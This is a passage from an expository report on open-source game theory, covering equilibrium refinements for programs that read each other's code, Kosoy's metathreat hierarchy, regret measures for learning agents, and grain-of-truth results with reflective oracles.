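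Two DefectBots are not a proper equilibrium. Against an opponent who nearly always submits DefectBot, PatronBot earns a full point less than DefectBot, while CliqueBot earns almost as much, so a proper equilibrium requires PatronBot to be a much rarer mistake than CliqueBot. If CliqueBot comes up one time in a thousand and PatronBot one time in a million, CliqueBot earns 1.002 and DefectBot 1.000004. The thermodynamic formula also makes PatronBot far rarer than CliqueBot, so it rules out the two DefectBots as well.

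### Is this just proper equilibrium?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked Kosoy whether her equilibria differ meaningfully from proper equilibria. She thought it plausible that at zero temperature they do not. At a positive temperature, her formula constrains the probabilities more tightly than Myerson's condition does, though she was not sure that this matters. Her formula also extends more naturally to games with infinitely many strategies.

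Kosoy also stated that every zero-temperature equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, but this is not true in general. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* that the limits of the ordinary logit formula can fail to be trembling-hand perfect.

A game with FairBot, PrudentBot and CooperateBot shows how this happens. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other and with copies of themselves, so they earn the same except against CooperateBot, where FairBot gets 3 and PrudentBot gets 5. In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy must still be a best response when the other player chooses every program, including CooperateBot, with at least some small probability. PrudentBot is then the only best response, so FairBot is never played. Proper equilibrium gives the same result.

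At low temperature, however, a player who submits CooperateBot gets about 1.5 points less, because PrudentBot exploits it. CooperateBot therefore becomes exponentially rare, so PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot shrinks much faster than the temperature. In the limit, each player submits FairBot and PrudentBot with equal probability. Zero-temperature and proper equilibria therefore differ, although both players get 3 points either way.

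The formula ends up treating two strategies as equals whenever only exponentially rare mistakes could separate them. Hou and colleagues avoid this with a variant that calculates each player's payoffs as if the others gave every strategy at least some minimum probability. The variant lowers that minimum much more slowly than the temperature. In the game with FairBot, it would choose PrudentBot.

### A threat that survives every test

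Even with a better formula, this kind of refinement leaves most of the equilibria in place. Kosoy's example is p-CliqueBot, a version of CliqueBot that cooperates with its copies only with probability p. With p = 0.01, two copies earn 1.03 each, hardly better than mutual defection.

But a player who submits anything else gets at most 1, losing at least 0.03. As mistakes become rarer, their effect on expected payoffs shrinks to zero, so it eventually becomes smaller than this loss. Two p-CliqueBots therefore pass the thermodynamic test for every p above zero, as Kosoy says, and for the same reason they are trembling-hand perfect and proper. The test removes only p = 0, which is DefectBot. The equilibrium in which one player gets 3.8 and the other 1.8 also passes, because either player would lose by leaving it.

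Refinements do not guarantee efficiency in other games either. Anagnostides and colleagues study congestion games, where each player chooses a route or resource that slows down as more players use it. They show that known bounds on how inefficient a Nash equilibrium can be also apply to perfect and proper equilibria.

McKelvey and Palfrey's theory gives a stricter way to choose an equilibrium using temperature. At a very high temperature, every strategy is equally likely. Lowering the temperature gradually and following the equilibrium along a continuous path leads to a single Nash equilibrium in all but exceptional games. In a game with DefectBot, CliqueBot and the p-CliqueBot with p = 1/2, the path leads to CliqueBot. CliqueBot earns the most when all three are equally likely, and its lead grows as the temperature falls.

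But the result depends on how many strings count as each program. In Kosoy's version, a CliqueBot recognises any string that begins with the right text, and each bit removed from that text doubles the number of such strings. Suppose the half-cooperating program's text is one bit shorter than CliqueBot's, so that it has twice as many strings. At the start of the path, the half-cooperating program then gains 0.625 over DefectBot, while CliqueBot gains only 0.5 over DefectBot. The path therefore leads to the half-cooperating program, and the players get 2.25 each. The outcome depends on the length of the programs' texts, although that length has nothing to do with the game.

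*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) criticises logit models for how they handle duplicate options. In program games, duplicates also slow the removal of DefectBot. If there are 1,000 defecting texts for every CliqueBot, at a temperature of 0.1 there is an equilibrium in which each player submits CliqueBot only about one time in a thousand. This equilibrium disappears only when the temperature falls below about 0.005.

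### The metathreat hierarchy

Kosoy concluded that the set of programs had to be smaller. She describes a p-CliqueBot as an infinite tower of threats. The first threat is to defect against anybody who does not cooperate with probability p. The second is to defect against anybody who does not make the first threat, and each later threat enforces the one before it in the same way. If the tower were finite, nobody would have a reason to make the last threat, because no further threat would enforce it. Nobody would then have a reason to make the threat before it, and so on back to the first.

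Her metathreat hierarchy has a highest level. At level 0, which is the base game, a strategy is a move. At level 1, a strategy is a rule that picks a move in response to the opponent's move, and it may use r coin flips to do so. At level 2, a strategy picks a level-1 strategy in response to the opponent's level-1 strategy, and each further level does the same with the strategies of the level below.

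To find the expected payoffs of two level-1 rules, we start with any pair of moves and repeatedly replace each player's move with their rule's response to the other's move. This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. In the long run, each pair of moves occurs with a fixed frequency, and these frequencies (the chain's stationary distribution) determine the expected payoffs. At higher levels, the chain runs over strategies of the level below, and we work down level by level until only moves are left.

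The long-run frequencies must not depend on the starting moves, so Kosoy requires each rule to have at least one response that it has some chance of giving, whatever the opponent does. This excludes exact tit for tat, because two copies would defect forever if both started by defecting and cooperate forever if both started by cooperating. The closest permitted rule always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates after defection with probability 2^(−r), about one in a thousand for r = 10. Two copies of this rule eventually reach mutual cooperation and never leave it, so their owners get 3 each.

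The hierarchy quickly becomes unwieldy. With two coin flips, the Prisoner's Dilemma has 254 rules at level 1, and the number of rules at level 2 has almost 2,000 digits.

### What happens at level 1

Kosoy conjectured, without proof, that with enough coin flips the near-copy of tit for tat is the only zero-temperature equilibrium at level 1. Mutual cooperation would then be the only outcome.

Part of the reasoning is easy to check. If a player cooperates a fraction x of the time against this rule, the opponent cooperates almost equally often, so the player earns about 1 + 3x − x², the same formula as for two p-CliqueBots. But here the player can raise x without triggering punishment, because a level-1 rule responds only to moves and cannot enforce a particular x. The payoff is highest at x = 1, when the player always cooperates.

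Mutual defection is an equilibrium at level 1, but it is unstable. Any rule that always defects after a defection does as well against DefectBot as DefectBot does. At low temperature, the players therefore spread their choices evenly over all such rules, which on average respond to cooperation by cooperating about half the time. Against these rules, occasionally offering cooperation raises a player's payoff. With r = 10, the near-copy of tit for tat gets about 1.002 instead of 1, so always defecting cannot be the limit.

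There appears to be no published proof or refutation of Kosoy's conjecture, but the same argument about ties shows that it cannot be right exactly as stated. Suppose both players use only the near-copy of tit for tat. Every rule that always cooperates after cooperation then earns exactly 3, however often it would forgive a defection, because it never meets one. Any rule that sometimes defects after cooperation loses a fixed amount, so such rules become exponentially rare, while the tied rules end up with equal probabilities, as with FairBot and PrudentBot. If the players' temperatures differ, this holds at least for the player with the higher one. The limit therefore does not consist only of the least forgiving rule.

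An even mixture of the tied rules is not an equilibrium either. These rules forgive about half of all defections on average, so a player who cooperates half the time regardless would earn 3.125 against them. Mutual cooperation could still be the outcome at level 1, but it would require some other mixture of forgiving and unforgiving rules.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, asked Kosoy whether the result depends only on how the players rank the four outcomes. She answered that it also depends on the size of the payoffs. If the temptation payoff is 7 instead of 5, the ranking is the same, but taking turns exploiting each other yields 3.5 on average, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Against the near-copy of tit for tat, a player who cooperates a fraction x of the time earns about 1 + 5x − 3x². This is highest at x = 5/6, at about 3.08, so both players would rather cooperate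 less than fully.

### Higher levels

Kosoy left open whether the outcomes converge as the level rises, and whether they are Pareto efficient at high levels, or perhaps at every level above zero. She did not know what the equilibrium strategies look like even for the Prisoner's Dilemma at level 2. If high levels guaranteed efficiency, the hierarchy would rule out outcomes that the refinements cannot, such as that of two p-CliqueBots with a small p. It would not necessarily choose between equal and unequal outcomes, since both can be efficient.

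*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, a later essay, describes the metathreat hierarchy and adds that fairly little is known about it. According to the essay, the hierarchy's main advantage is that both players can be at the same level, whereas in other schemes one player has to predict the other from a level above. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a player who can read the other's decision procedure might throw away the steering wheel, knowing that the other will see this and swerve. If both players reason this way, they crash. The hierarchy also extends easily to more than two players, but in general it produces correlated moves, as if the players could see shared random numbers.

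Kosoy intended the hierarchy as a standard for how agents should decide in any game, including games where the players have different roles. She describes an agent that would meet the standard at level 1 by deciding in two stages. In the first stage, it estimates the expected payoff of each possible rule and picks one with the thermodynamic probabilities. In the second, it predicts the opponent's move and applies the rule, with enough computing power to be certain which rule the opponent picked in the first stage.

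The standard generalises superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who reason identically should each choose the strategy that is best if all of them choose it. Fourny (2017) extends superrationality differently, with a Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium in which each player assumes that the opponents would have predicted any decision the player might make. This equilibrium is unique and Pareto optimal when it exists, but some games have none, and the definition excludes mixed strategies and ties between payoffs.

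### Refinements with a random deadline

In 2019, Kosoy suggested looking for proper or thermodynamic equilibria in the anytime game. In that game, constant-memory programs that see only each other's answers cannot compare source code as p-CliqueBots do.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) develops a closely related idea for repeated games, in which the temperature does not reach zero before the rest of the analysis begins. An anytime game with only two programs, DefectBot and a tit for tat that reacts after one step, shows why. Against DefectBot, tit for tat loses only on the first step, which lowers its payoff by 0.001 if the stopping probability η is 0.001.

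At a temperature of 0.01, such a small loss leaves tit for tat about 90% as likely as DefectBot, even against a constant defector. Once a good share of opponents use tit for tat, it earns much more than DefectBot, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium. At a temperature of 0.00005, the same loss makes tit for tat about 500 million times less likely than DefectBot, and mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again. The temperature should therefore be low compared with the payoffs but high compared with η.

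The two-program comparison leaves out programs that always cooperate. Against tit for tat, these programs earn as much as tit for tat itself does, so the formula gives the two kinds about the same probability. If opponents were split equally between them, a constant defector would earn about 5 against the programs that always cooperate and 1 against tit for tat. That averages 3, the same as the cooperating programs earn, so cooperating would have no advantage over defecting.

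Kosoy conjectured in 2023 that this range of temperatures leads to Pareto efficiency in any repeated game, provided that the strategies are finite automata with enough states. The conjecture can hold only if soft choice removes the repeated-game counterparts of p-CliqueBots. For example, two automata could insist on defecting together every tenth round and punish any other behaviour with permanent defection. They would earn 2.8 each, less than the 3 each from full cooperation, but either player would lose heavily if caught deviating. Kosoy has also proposed reaching efficient outcomes through learning. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes such an algorithm, which arguably leads to Pareto-optimal results in repeated games.

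## What does learning theory ask of an agent that is shown its opponent's code?

In 2019, Kosoy suggested studying open-source games through a population of agents that learn. Two agents meet for a one-shot game, read each other's source code, and then both move. New pairs then form, and the process repeats many times. The agents learn how to reason about code from their encounters, instead of being given a proof search like DupocBot's. Kosoy described this in a couple of sentences and left most of the details open, including how the pairs form and what the agents remember.

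A learner starts out knowing nothing about its opponents, so it can't choose well in every encounter. Kosoy therefore looks for a guarantee that, over the whole sequence, the payoff the learner loses through ignorance becomes small relative to the number of encounters. Learning theorists call this loss "regret", and their measures of it differ in what they compare the learner's payoff with.

### External, policy and Bayesian regret

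Suppose that a learner makes the moves a₁, …, a_T in T encounters while its opponents make the moves b₁, …, b_T. Its external regret is

max over moves a of [ u(a, b₁) + … + u(a, b_T) ] − [ u(a₁, b₁) + … + u(a_T, b_T) ].

The first bracket is what the learner would have earned by making the same move every time, if its opponents had still done what they did. An algorithm has "no regret" if the difference grows more slowly than T. A regret of √T, for example, is 1,000 after a million encounters, or 0.001 per encounter.

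This comparison makes sense if the opponent is something like the weather, which takes no notice of the learner. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that it loses its meaning when the opponent reacts. It then describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the moves the learner really made while the learner secretly makes different ones. They propose policy regret instead:

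max over moves a of [ u₁(a) + u₂(a, a) + … + u_T(a, …, a) ] − the learner's expected total payoff.

Here uₜ depends on all the learner's moves up to encounter t, so it reflects how the opponent would have responded to them.

A more recent definition suits programs better because it compares whole policies. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the opponent's policy in each encounter is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies, including the current one. If the learner keeps the same policy for m encounters, the opponent settles on a stationary response to it. Policy regret is the gap between the learner's payoff and what the best fixed policy would have earned against the opponent's stationary response to it. With m = 1, the opponent responds only to the learner's current policy, as a program does when it reads the learner's current code.

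A learner's prior is the probability it gives to each hypothesis about its environment before the first encounter. The learner's regret under a hypothesis is the payoff the best policy would get if that hypothesis were true, minus the payoff the learner would get. Bayesian regret is the average of these regrets, weighted by the prior.

For example, suppose a learner gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that all opponents defect, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that they all predict its move and copy it. If it cooperates in the first encounter, it finds out which is true. It loses 1 point if the opponents defect and nothing if they copy, so its Bayesian regret is 0.5, however many encounters follow. A learner that always defects never finds out. If the opponents copy, it loses 2 points in every encounter, so its Bayesian regret over T encounters is T. Bayesian regret includes the opponents' reactions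 here because the hypotheses describe them.

### Why the choice of regret decides the outcome

This example is original to this report and uses the payoffs from the first table. Every opponent simulates the learner and copies the simulated move. If the simulation uses the same random bits as the learner, the opponent's move always matches the learner's, so the learner earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

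External regret nevertheless favours defection. With the opponent's move held fixed, defection dominates cooperation, so each time the learner cooperates, it falls at least 1 point further behind a constant defector. A learner whose average external regret shrinks to zero has to defect in nearly every encounter, whatever its opponents can read, and against these opponents it earns about 1 point per encounter. Policy regret compares the 3 points per encounter from always cooperating with the 1 point from always defecting, so a learner that keeps policy regret low has to cooperate nearly always.

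Now suppose that the random bits are private and the learner cooperates with probability p. The simulated learner independently cooperates with the same probability. The learner earns 3p on average when it cooperates and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p when it defects, so defecting looks better by 1 + p at every value of p. Yet the learner's overall average is 1 + 3p − p², the same as for two p-CliqueBots, and it rises all the way to p = 1.

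| Probability of cooperating (p) | Average when it cooperates | Average when it defects | Overall average | External regret per encounter | Policy regret per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 3 | – | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A learner that compares its own moves will wrongly learn to defect here. At p = 0.5, about 20 encounters are enough to show fairly clearly that defecting scores higher, so the learner defects more often. Its opponents then do the same, and its average score falls towards 1. To discover that it should cooperate more, it would have to compare long stretches of play at different values of p. Increasing p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the average by only 0.19, and the learner needs around 800 encounters at each value before this gain is twice its standard error.

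The same algorithm can therefore learn to cooperate in one case and defect in the other. EXP3, a standard algorithm, keeps a probability for each move and adjusts it based on its payoffs. With shared bits, it receives 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it learns to cooperate, whereas with private bits it learns to defect.

Kosoy had argued along these lines in the discussion below Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), using Newcomb's problem as her example. A player can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the second box. Kosoy regards this as essentially a Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot, with taking one box as the cooperative move. If the problem repeats, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm learns to take one box because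 that earns more. She added that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. If the predictor responds only to the agent's probabilities, the agent will find this hard to discover from experience.

Another weakness of external regret is that an algorithm can lower it by making the alternatives look bad instead of by choosing well, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari note. The constant defector in the table does this. Its opponents all defect, and no other action would have scored higher against defectors, so it has no external regret.

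*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows with a small example that low policy regret and low external regret can even be incompatible. If a player's last two moves were the same, the player gets 1/2 for repeating that move and 1 for switching. If the last two moves differed, the player gets nothing. Repeating one move forever earns 1/2 per round, and no sequence does better in the long run. But the other move would have earned 1 in each of those rounds, so external regret grows by 1/2 per round. The player can keep external regret low only by earning almost nothing.

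Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use stable no-external-regret algorithms, such as EXP3. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves would hardly affect its behaviour. This result helps little in a program game, where an opponent that reads code can reverse its move as soon as the learner's program changes.

### What no learner can guarantee

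Low policy regret is a better target, but no algorithm can achieve it against every possible opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first move. One first move gives the learner the worst possible result in every later round, and any other gives it the best. The learner cannot know which move is the bad one. With two moves to choose from, any learner plays one of them first with probability at least 1/2, and an opponent that punishes that move makes the learner lose, on average, at least half of what it could have earned. The learner's external regret against this opponent is zero, since no later move would have helped.

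Another of their opponents runs the learner's own algorithm, EXP3, and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. This pushes EXP3 towards choosing all its options equally often, and its losses keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. A player who stuck to any single option would lose far less.

The learner can do better if the opponent reacts only to the last m moves. It can then divide the rounds into batches, make the same move throughout each batch, and pass only the batch's average payoff to an ordinary learning algorithm. Earlier batches affect the opponent's behaviour in at most the first m rounds of a new batch, so the average mostly reflects how the opponent responds to a player who keeps making that move. With a fixed number of available moves, Arora, Dekel and Tewari obtain a policy regret proportional to T^(2/3) over T rounds. Ignoring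 constants, a million rounds would require batches of about 100 and give a regret of about 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

### Can the true opponent be among the learner's hypotheses?

Many regret bounds also depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. In a program game, the environment includes the opponent. If the opponent is a learner too, one of its own hypotheses would have to describe the first learner.

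Kosoy explained the difficulty on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent itself. Its hypothesis space therefore can't include the agent or any opponent as complex as the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a more general form of the problem, in which an agent is part of the world it is trying to model and can use only models small enough to fit inside that world.

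Kosoy's answer is to allow incomplete hypotheses, which describe some regularity in the environment and leave the rest open. One example might be "if I cooperate, an opponent that simulates me will cooperate", which leaves open what else the opponent's code does. The learner values each hypothesis by the payoff it could guarantee itself if the hypothesis were true, whatever happens in the parts left open. Realizability then requires only that some of the learner's hypotheses hold. If a true hypothesis guarantees 3 points per encounter, a suitable learner eventually earns at least 3, even without a full model of its opponent.

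### Demski's case for learning from logic

Kosoy made her proposal in a long exchange with Abram Demski about whether agents need logic. Demski had compared single games to repeated ones a year earlier. In 2019, he added that access to source code is one of the things that make a single game resemble a repeated one, and that a theory of rational agents should capture this resemblance. Kosoy did not dispute the resemblance, which her anytime game uses, but she disagreed with him about where to start.

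Demski began with an analogy to prediction. An agent ultimately needs payoffs, but these may be rare and hard to learn from. Predictions can be checked all the time, so learning to predict helps an agent act well. Demski thought that logic could help in the same way, because an agent that makes up mathematical puzzles or plays imaginary games gets plenty of feedback on its reasoning. If an agent quickly became good at chess, we would suspect that it had learned from games it played in its head.

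Kosoy accepted the part about prediction, but for a different reason. Her usual requirement is a regret bound, which refers only to payoffs. To prove such bounds, she uses posterior sampling algorithms, which pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as if it were true. These algorithms have to make predictions to update the probabilities, so the proof connects prediction to payoff. She knew of no comparable result for logic, though she said she would be very interested to see one. DupocBot earns 3 points against its own copy by proving things, but that result covers only one pair of programs and doesn't guarantee anything over a sequence of opponents.

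This stems from a disagreement about method. Kosoy wants to state what an agent should achieve before deciding how it should work inside. She argued that we can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but we should be able to say what they are, since something made us want to study them. Demski suspected that she already had a fixed notion of regret and was looking for ways to achieve it, while he was still looking for a notion that captured what he wanted to understand. Kosoy replied that she did both.

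Demski also wanted agents to have a reasonable chance of getting some things right on the first try. An agent that learns from logic has many tries in thought before its first real one. Kosoy objected to describing this as something that learning agents cannot do, because learning theory studies what any agent can achieve. If something is provably impossible in learning theory, adding logic to the agent will not help. She also asked how an agent could learn the rules of chess without a sequence of experiences. Demski agreed that it could not, but pointed out that an agent that knows the rules still has to think to become a good player. Kosoy agreed that the bottleneck is sometimes computing time rather than experience.

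Demski's most serious challenge to the population proposal is about who chooses the sequence. He endorsed a criterion from Jack Gallagher, under which theorists should analyse a decision as part of a sequence without telling the decision algorithm what the sequence is. One of Demski's own earlier algorithms broke this rule. It chose whatever strategy had the best average record so far, and this solved some hard problems, but only if its trainers did the work of finding a suitable training sequence. Kosoy's population could have the same problem. A learner that has met mostly DefectBots may play the next game quite differently from one that has met mostly simulators, and the proposal does not specify which population is the right one.

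Kosoy thought that leaving the sequence out is worse, because a problem may then make no sense. If somebody stipulates that a predictor will be right even in the first round, she asks how the agent could know this. The agent might have met many predictors before, but then it has already learned that cooperating gives better results.

Demski's and Kosoy's views were closer than their slogans suggest. Both had learned from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Demski said he had learned from it how to think about partial models. Kosoy said it had helped move her towards incomplete models too, although she doubted that logic was the important part.

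### Turing reinforcement learning

Kosoy also sketched a way to get the benefits that Demski wanted without formal logic. In Turing reinforcement learning, the agent has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. The agent assumes from the start that running the same program again will give the same answer. Its incomplete hypotheses can describe parts of the world in terms of programs, such as "this opponent's move is whatever program P outputs". The agent decides which programs to run and when.

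Her main example has two programs that always give the same answers. P₁ is short but slow, and P₂ is long but fast. The agent can learn from a few observations that P₁ describes part of its environment, because short programs make simple hypotheses. But P₁ is so slow that its answers may arrive too late to be useful. Learning directly that P₂ describes the same part of the environment would take far more observations, because P₂ is long. The agent can instead use its free time to run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree, so that P₂ can replace P₁.

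In a program game, P₁ could be a full simulation of the opponent, and P₂ a large collection of shortcuts for recognising what different kinds of code do. A learner would need only a few encounters to discover that a simulation predicts the opponent's move. Between encounters, it could test its shortcuts on programs it wrote itself. Demski had this kind of practice in mind, and Kosoy presented it as a realisation of his idea.

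She hoped to turn the example into a formal requirement that treats the two kinds of evidence separately. The agent would need enough computations to learn the mathematical part and enough real observations to learn the physical part. She called the idea half-baked and said she had not worked out the details.

Demski described how such practice could help two AI systems that exchange code and have limited time to think before they move. Each system could spend the first part of that time playing smaller, randomly chosen games, trying only to score well in the current one. It might find that deciding early can be an advantage, because an opponent with less computing power can predict an early decision but not one that comes from a long calculation at the last moment.

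Kosoy showed how her agent could learn the same lesson over repeated encounters. Suppose that the predictor simulates the agent and plays whatever move it predicts, but defects if the agent runs a program that takes too much computation to simulate. The agent can then learn the incomplete hypothesis "if I run no such program and I cooperate, the predictor cooperates". This guarantees 3 points, so the agent learns to cooperate and to keep its own calculations easy enough to simulate. It could also learn exactly how the predictor's move depends on the agent's internal state. But that hypothesis does not predict that state, so it guarantees only the 1 point from mutual defection and does not affect what the agent does. The argument only works if the agent considers it possible that running a program affects the world in other ways than by returning an answer. Kosoy thought this realistic, but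 noted that it makes learning harder.

### What is the code of a program that learns?

CliqueBot's source code determines what it will do against any given opponent. A learner's behaviour also depends on its memory, which changes after every encounter, so the same learning program may defect in its first game and cooperate in its thousandth.

In Kosoy's version with the predictor, the learner's source code includes its memory. The predictor sees the random bits and the memory at the start of the round, so it can work out the learner's move. A learner with private bits can get much the same effect by making its random choice before it shows its code and storing the result in memory. The opponent then simulates a program whose move is already settled, so the private bits no longer keep it from predicting that move.

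Kosoy claims that an agent will learn to take both boxes, the equivalent of defecting, if the predictor analyses its fixed source code and ignores its choices. Nothing the agent tries affects the predictor, so the agent only ever observes that defecting does better. A designer might well get a better result by choosing the more cooperative of two learning algorithms, but the agent cannot discover this because it never runs with different source code. If the predictor instead learns from the agent's past choices, Kosoy expects the agent to cooperate, provided that it cares enough about later rounds.

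Demski found this last condition unsatisfying. An agent that cares mostly about the present, or expects no further encounters of this kind, will defect, even though it would have done better if it were predictably cooperative. Kosoy answered that an agent that gives up later gains for an immediate one is acting on its own preferences. She also considers only agents that care about the distant future, since others have no time to learn.

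Showing one's memory is also dangerous, because a complete memory contains every move the learner has ever made, and a new opponent can punish it for something it did in its first game against somebody else. No learner can guarantee low policy regret against such an opponent. Kosoy calls situations in which one mistake does permanent damage "traps", and treats them as a separate problem. In her population, a guarantee would have to assume either that opponents do not punish learners in this way or that learners can delete their records.

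Counting memory as code also makes it less clear when two agents are the same. Two copies of one learning program with different histories then have different code, so CliqueBot's test would make them defect. If memory does not count, they pass the test but may still make different moves.

### Programs that the learner has never met

In a large population, a learner will rarely see the same source code twice. It can use its experience only if programs that resemble each other in some recognisable way also behave alike. If each new program's behaviour were unrelated to that of earlier programs, and the learner had no time to run it, the learner could learn from past encounters only how common each kind of behaviour is.

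Suppose half of the opponents copy the learner's move and the rest always defect. A learner earns 1.5 on average by cooperating with everyone, 1 by defecting against everyone, and 2 by cooperating only with the copiers. The last option requires telling the opponents apart by their code, so a learner that cannot read code earns at least 0.5 less per encounter on average. This shortfall counts as regret only if the learner is compared with rules that choose a move based on the opponent's code. Compared only with "always cooperate" and "always defect", the learner that cooperates with everyone has no policy regret.

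A richer set of rules makes the guarantee more valuable but harder to achieve, because the learner has to find the best rule among more candidates and learn which features of a program's text matter. Kosoy once joked about a "predictor" that was a single line of code outputting "defect", with a comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the reader will defect. A learner should treat this program as DefectBot. Kosoy told the joke to question whether an agent should be expected to cooperate with very weak predictors. Demski agreed that the agent should ignore some predictors because they are so weak, but neither specified exactly how weak a predictor must be.

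Even a strong guarantee for each learner does not determine how the population will behave. If every agent always defects, whatever code it sees, each has zero policy regret, because no other policy would have earned more against such opponents. Kosoy wrote in the discussion below Finnveden's post that it is generally more reasonable to expect good agents to reach a Nash equilibrium than a Pareto-efficient outcome. She thought learning might still lead to the efficient equilibria from most starting points when agents can see each other's code.

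Demski wanted a stronger guarantee. He wrote that an algorithm cannot guarantee an efficient outcome against arbitrary opponents, but could guarantee one against opponents that use the same algorithm. Kosoy asked how much two algorithms could differ and still count as the same, and whether the guarantee would make the agent do worse in other situations. She moved towards his position later in the discussion, when she noticed that her metathreat idea seemed to extend to repeated games.

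## Do populations of learning agents come to cooperate?

There appears to be no published proof that agents who learn by reading each other's code come to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most theorems are about agents that see only past moves, and in some of them the agents end up defecting against each other. The first difficulty is prediction, because each agent's opponents are learning too.

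### Opponents as complex as the learner

A Bayesian learner comes to predict its opponent accurately if it initially gives the opponent's true strategy some nonzero probability, however small. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this probability a grain of truth. They proved in 1993 that if all players have a grain of truth and respond as well as they can to their beliefs, their play in an infinitely repeated game comes close to a Nash equilibrium of that game. The players in this result see each other's past moves but not each other's code.

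*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why the condition is hard to meet. Suppose player 2's list lacks player 1's best strategy. Player 2 can add it, but this changes player 2's beliefs and perhaps player 2's own best strategy, which may then be missing from player 1's list. If player 1 adds that strategy, player 1's best strategy may change in turn, and player 2's list may lack the new one. A list that works has to contain the best responses to beliefs over that same list.

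*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple list of strategies that Kalai and Lehrer found for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round, or indefinitely, and defects forever once that round arrives or either player defects. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also on the list. For instance, a player who is sure that the opponent will start defecting in round 50 starts in round 49. Players with this list learn to predict each other, but they need not cooperate. If each is confident enough that the other will defect from the start, both defect forever and both predictions are correct.

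For richer lists, John Nachbar proved impossibility theorems in 1997 and 2005. They apply to repeated games such as matching pennies, where no move is always best and a player would rather move second than first. According to Wyeth and colleagues' summary, no class of strategies for such a game can meet all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the moves.
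- For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

In matching pennies, two deterministic players cannot both predict each other correctly and both play a best response. If both predictions are correct, one player predicts its own loss and would do better by switching. The theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection dominates there, so the simple list does not contradict the theorem. But a general learner has to handle both kinds of game.

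### Reflective oracles

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) presents a very large class of strategies with a grain of truth. The strategies are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A strategy can query whether a given program outputs "cooperate" on a given input with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

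The random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether it is itself more likely than not to cooperate, and then do the opposite of the answer. An oracle that answered without randomness would always be wrong about this program. A reflective oracle answers yes half the time, so the program cooperates with probability 1/2 and neither answer is wrong. If a program might run forever, the oracle assigns the probability that it never stops to the possible moves.

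A learner can list all programs that use the oracle and give each one a positive probability. It can then use the oracle to compare the expected payoffs of its moves and find a best response to these beliefs. This best response is also a program that uses the oracle, so it is on every learner's list.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this class because the class violates its condition about deterministic strategies. The class contains a strategy that, in round t, plays the opposite of what the t-th program on the list would play. Every deterministic strategy is somewhere on the list, so each one eventually makes a move that this strategy would never make at that point.

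The 2016 paper suggested that the class also meets Kalai and Lehrer's original conditions, and Wyeth and colleagues proved it. In a repeated game whose rules they know, Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play almost as they would in a near-equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing each side about half the time, although the definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require them to randomise.

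Another theorem covers players who don't know what game they are playing or that they have opponents. If each player uses posterior sampling, the probability that its strategy is nearly a best response tends to 1.

Neither theorem implies that the players cooperate. Permanent defection is one of the many equilibrium outcomes that the folk theorem allows in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Showing the players each other's programs isn't enough to make them cooperate either. Wyeth and colleagues describe programs that have access to all the other programs, query the oracle about what they will do, and play a best response. These programs play a Nash equilibrium, and in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the only one is mutual defection. Each program treats its opponent's strategy as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the opponent is responding to its code.

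The theorems also require all players to use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and *Infra-Bayesian haggling* objects that choosing one is arbitrary. Wyeth and colleagues agree that a shared oracle is hard to justify, though they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture. No computer can run such an oracle exactly. For some reflective oracles, a program can compute successive approximations that converge to the right answers, but it cannot compute how close they are.

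### Treating one's own choice as evidence

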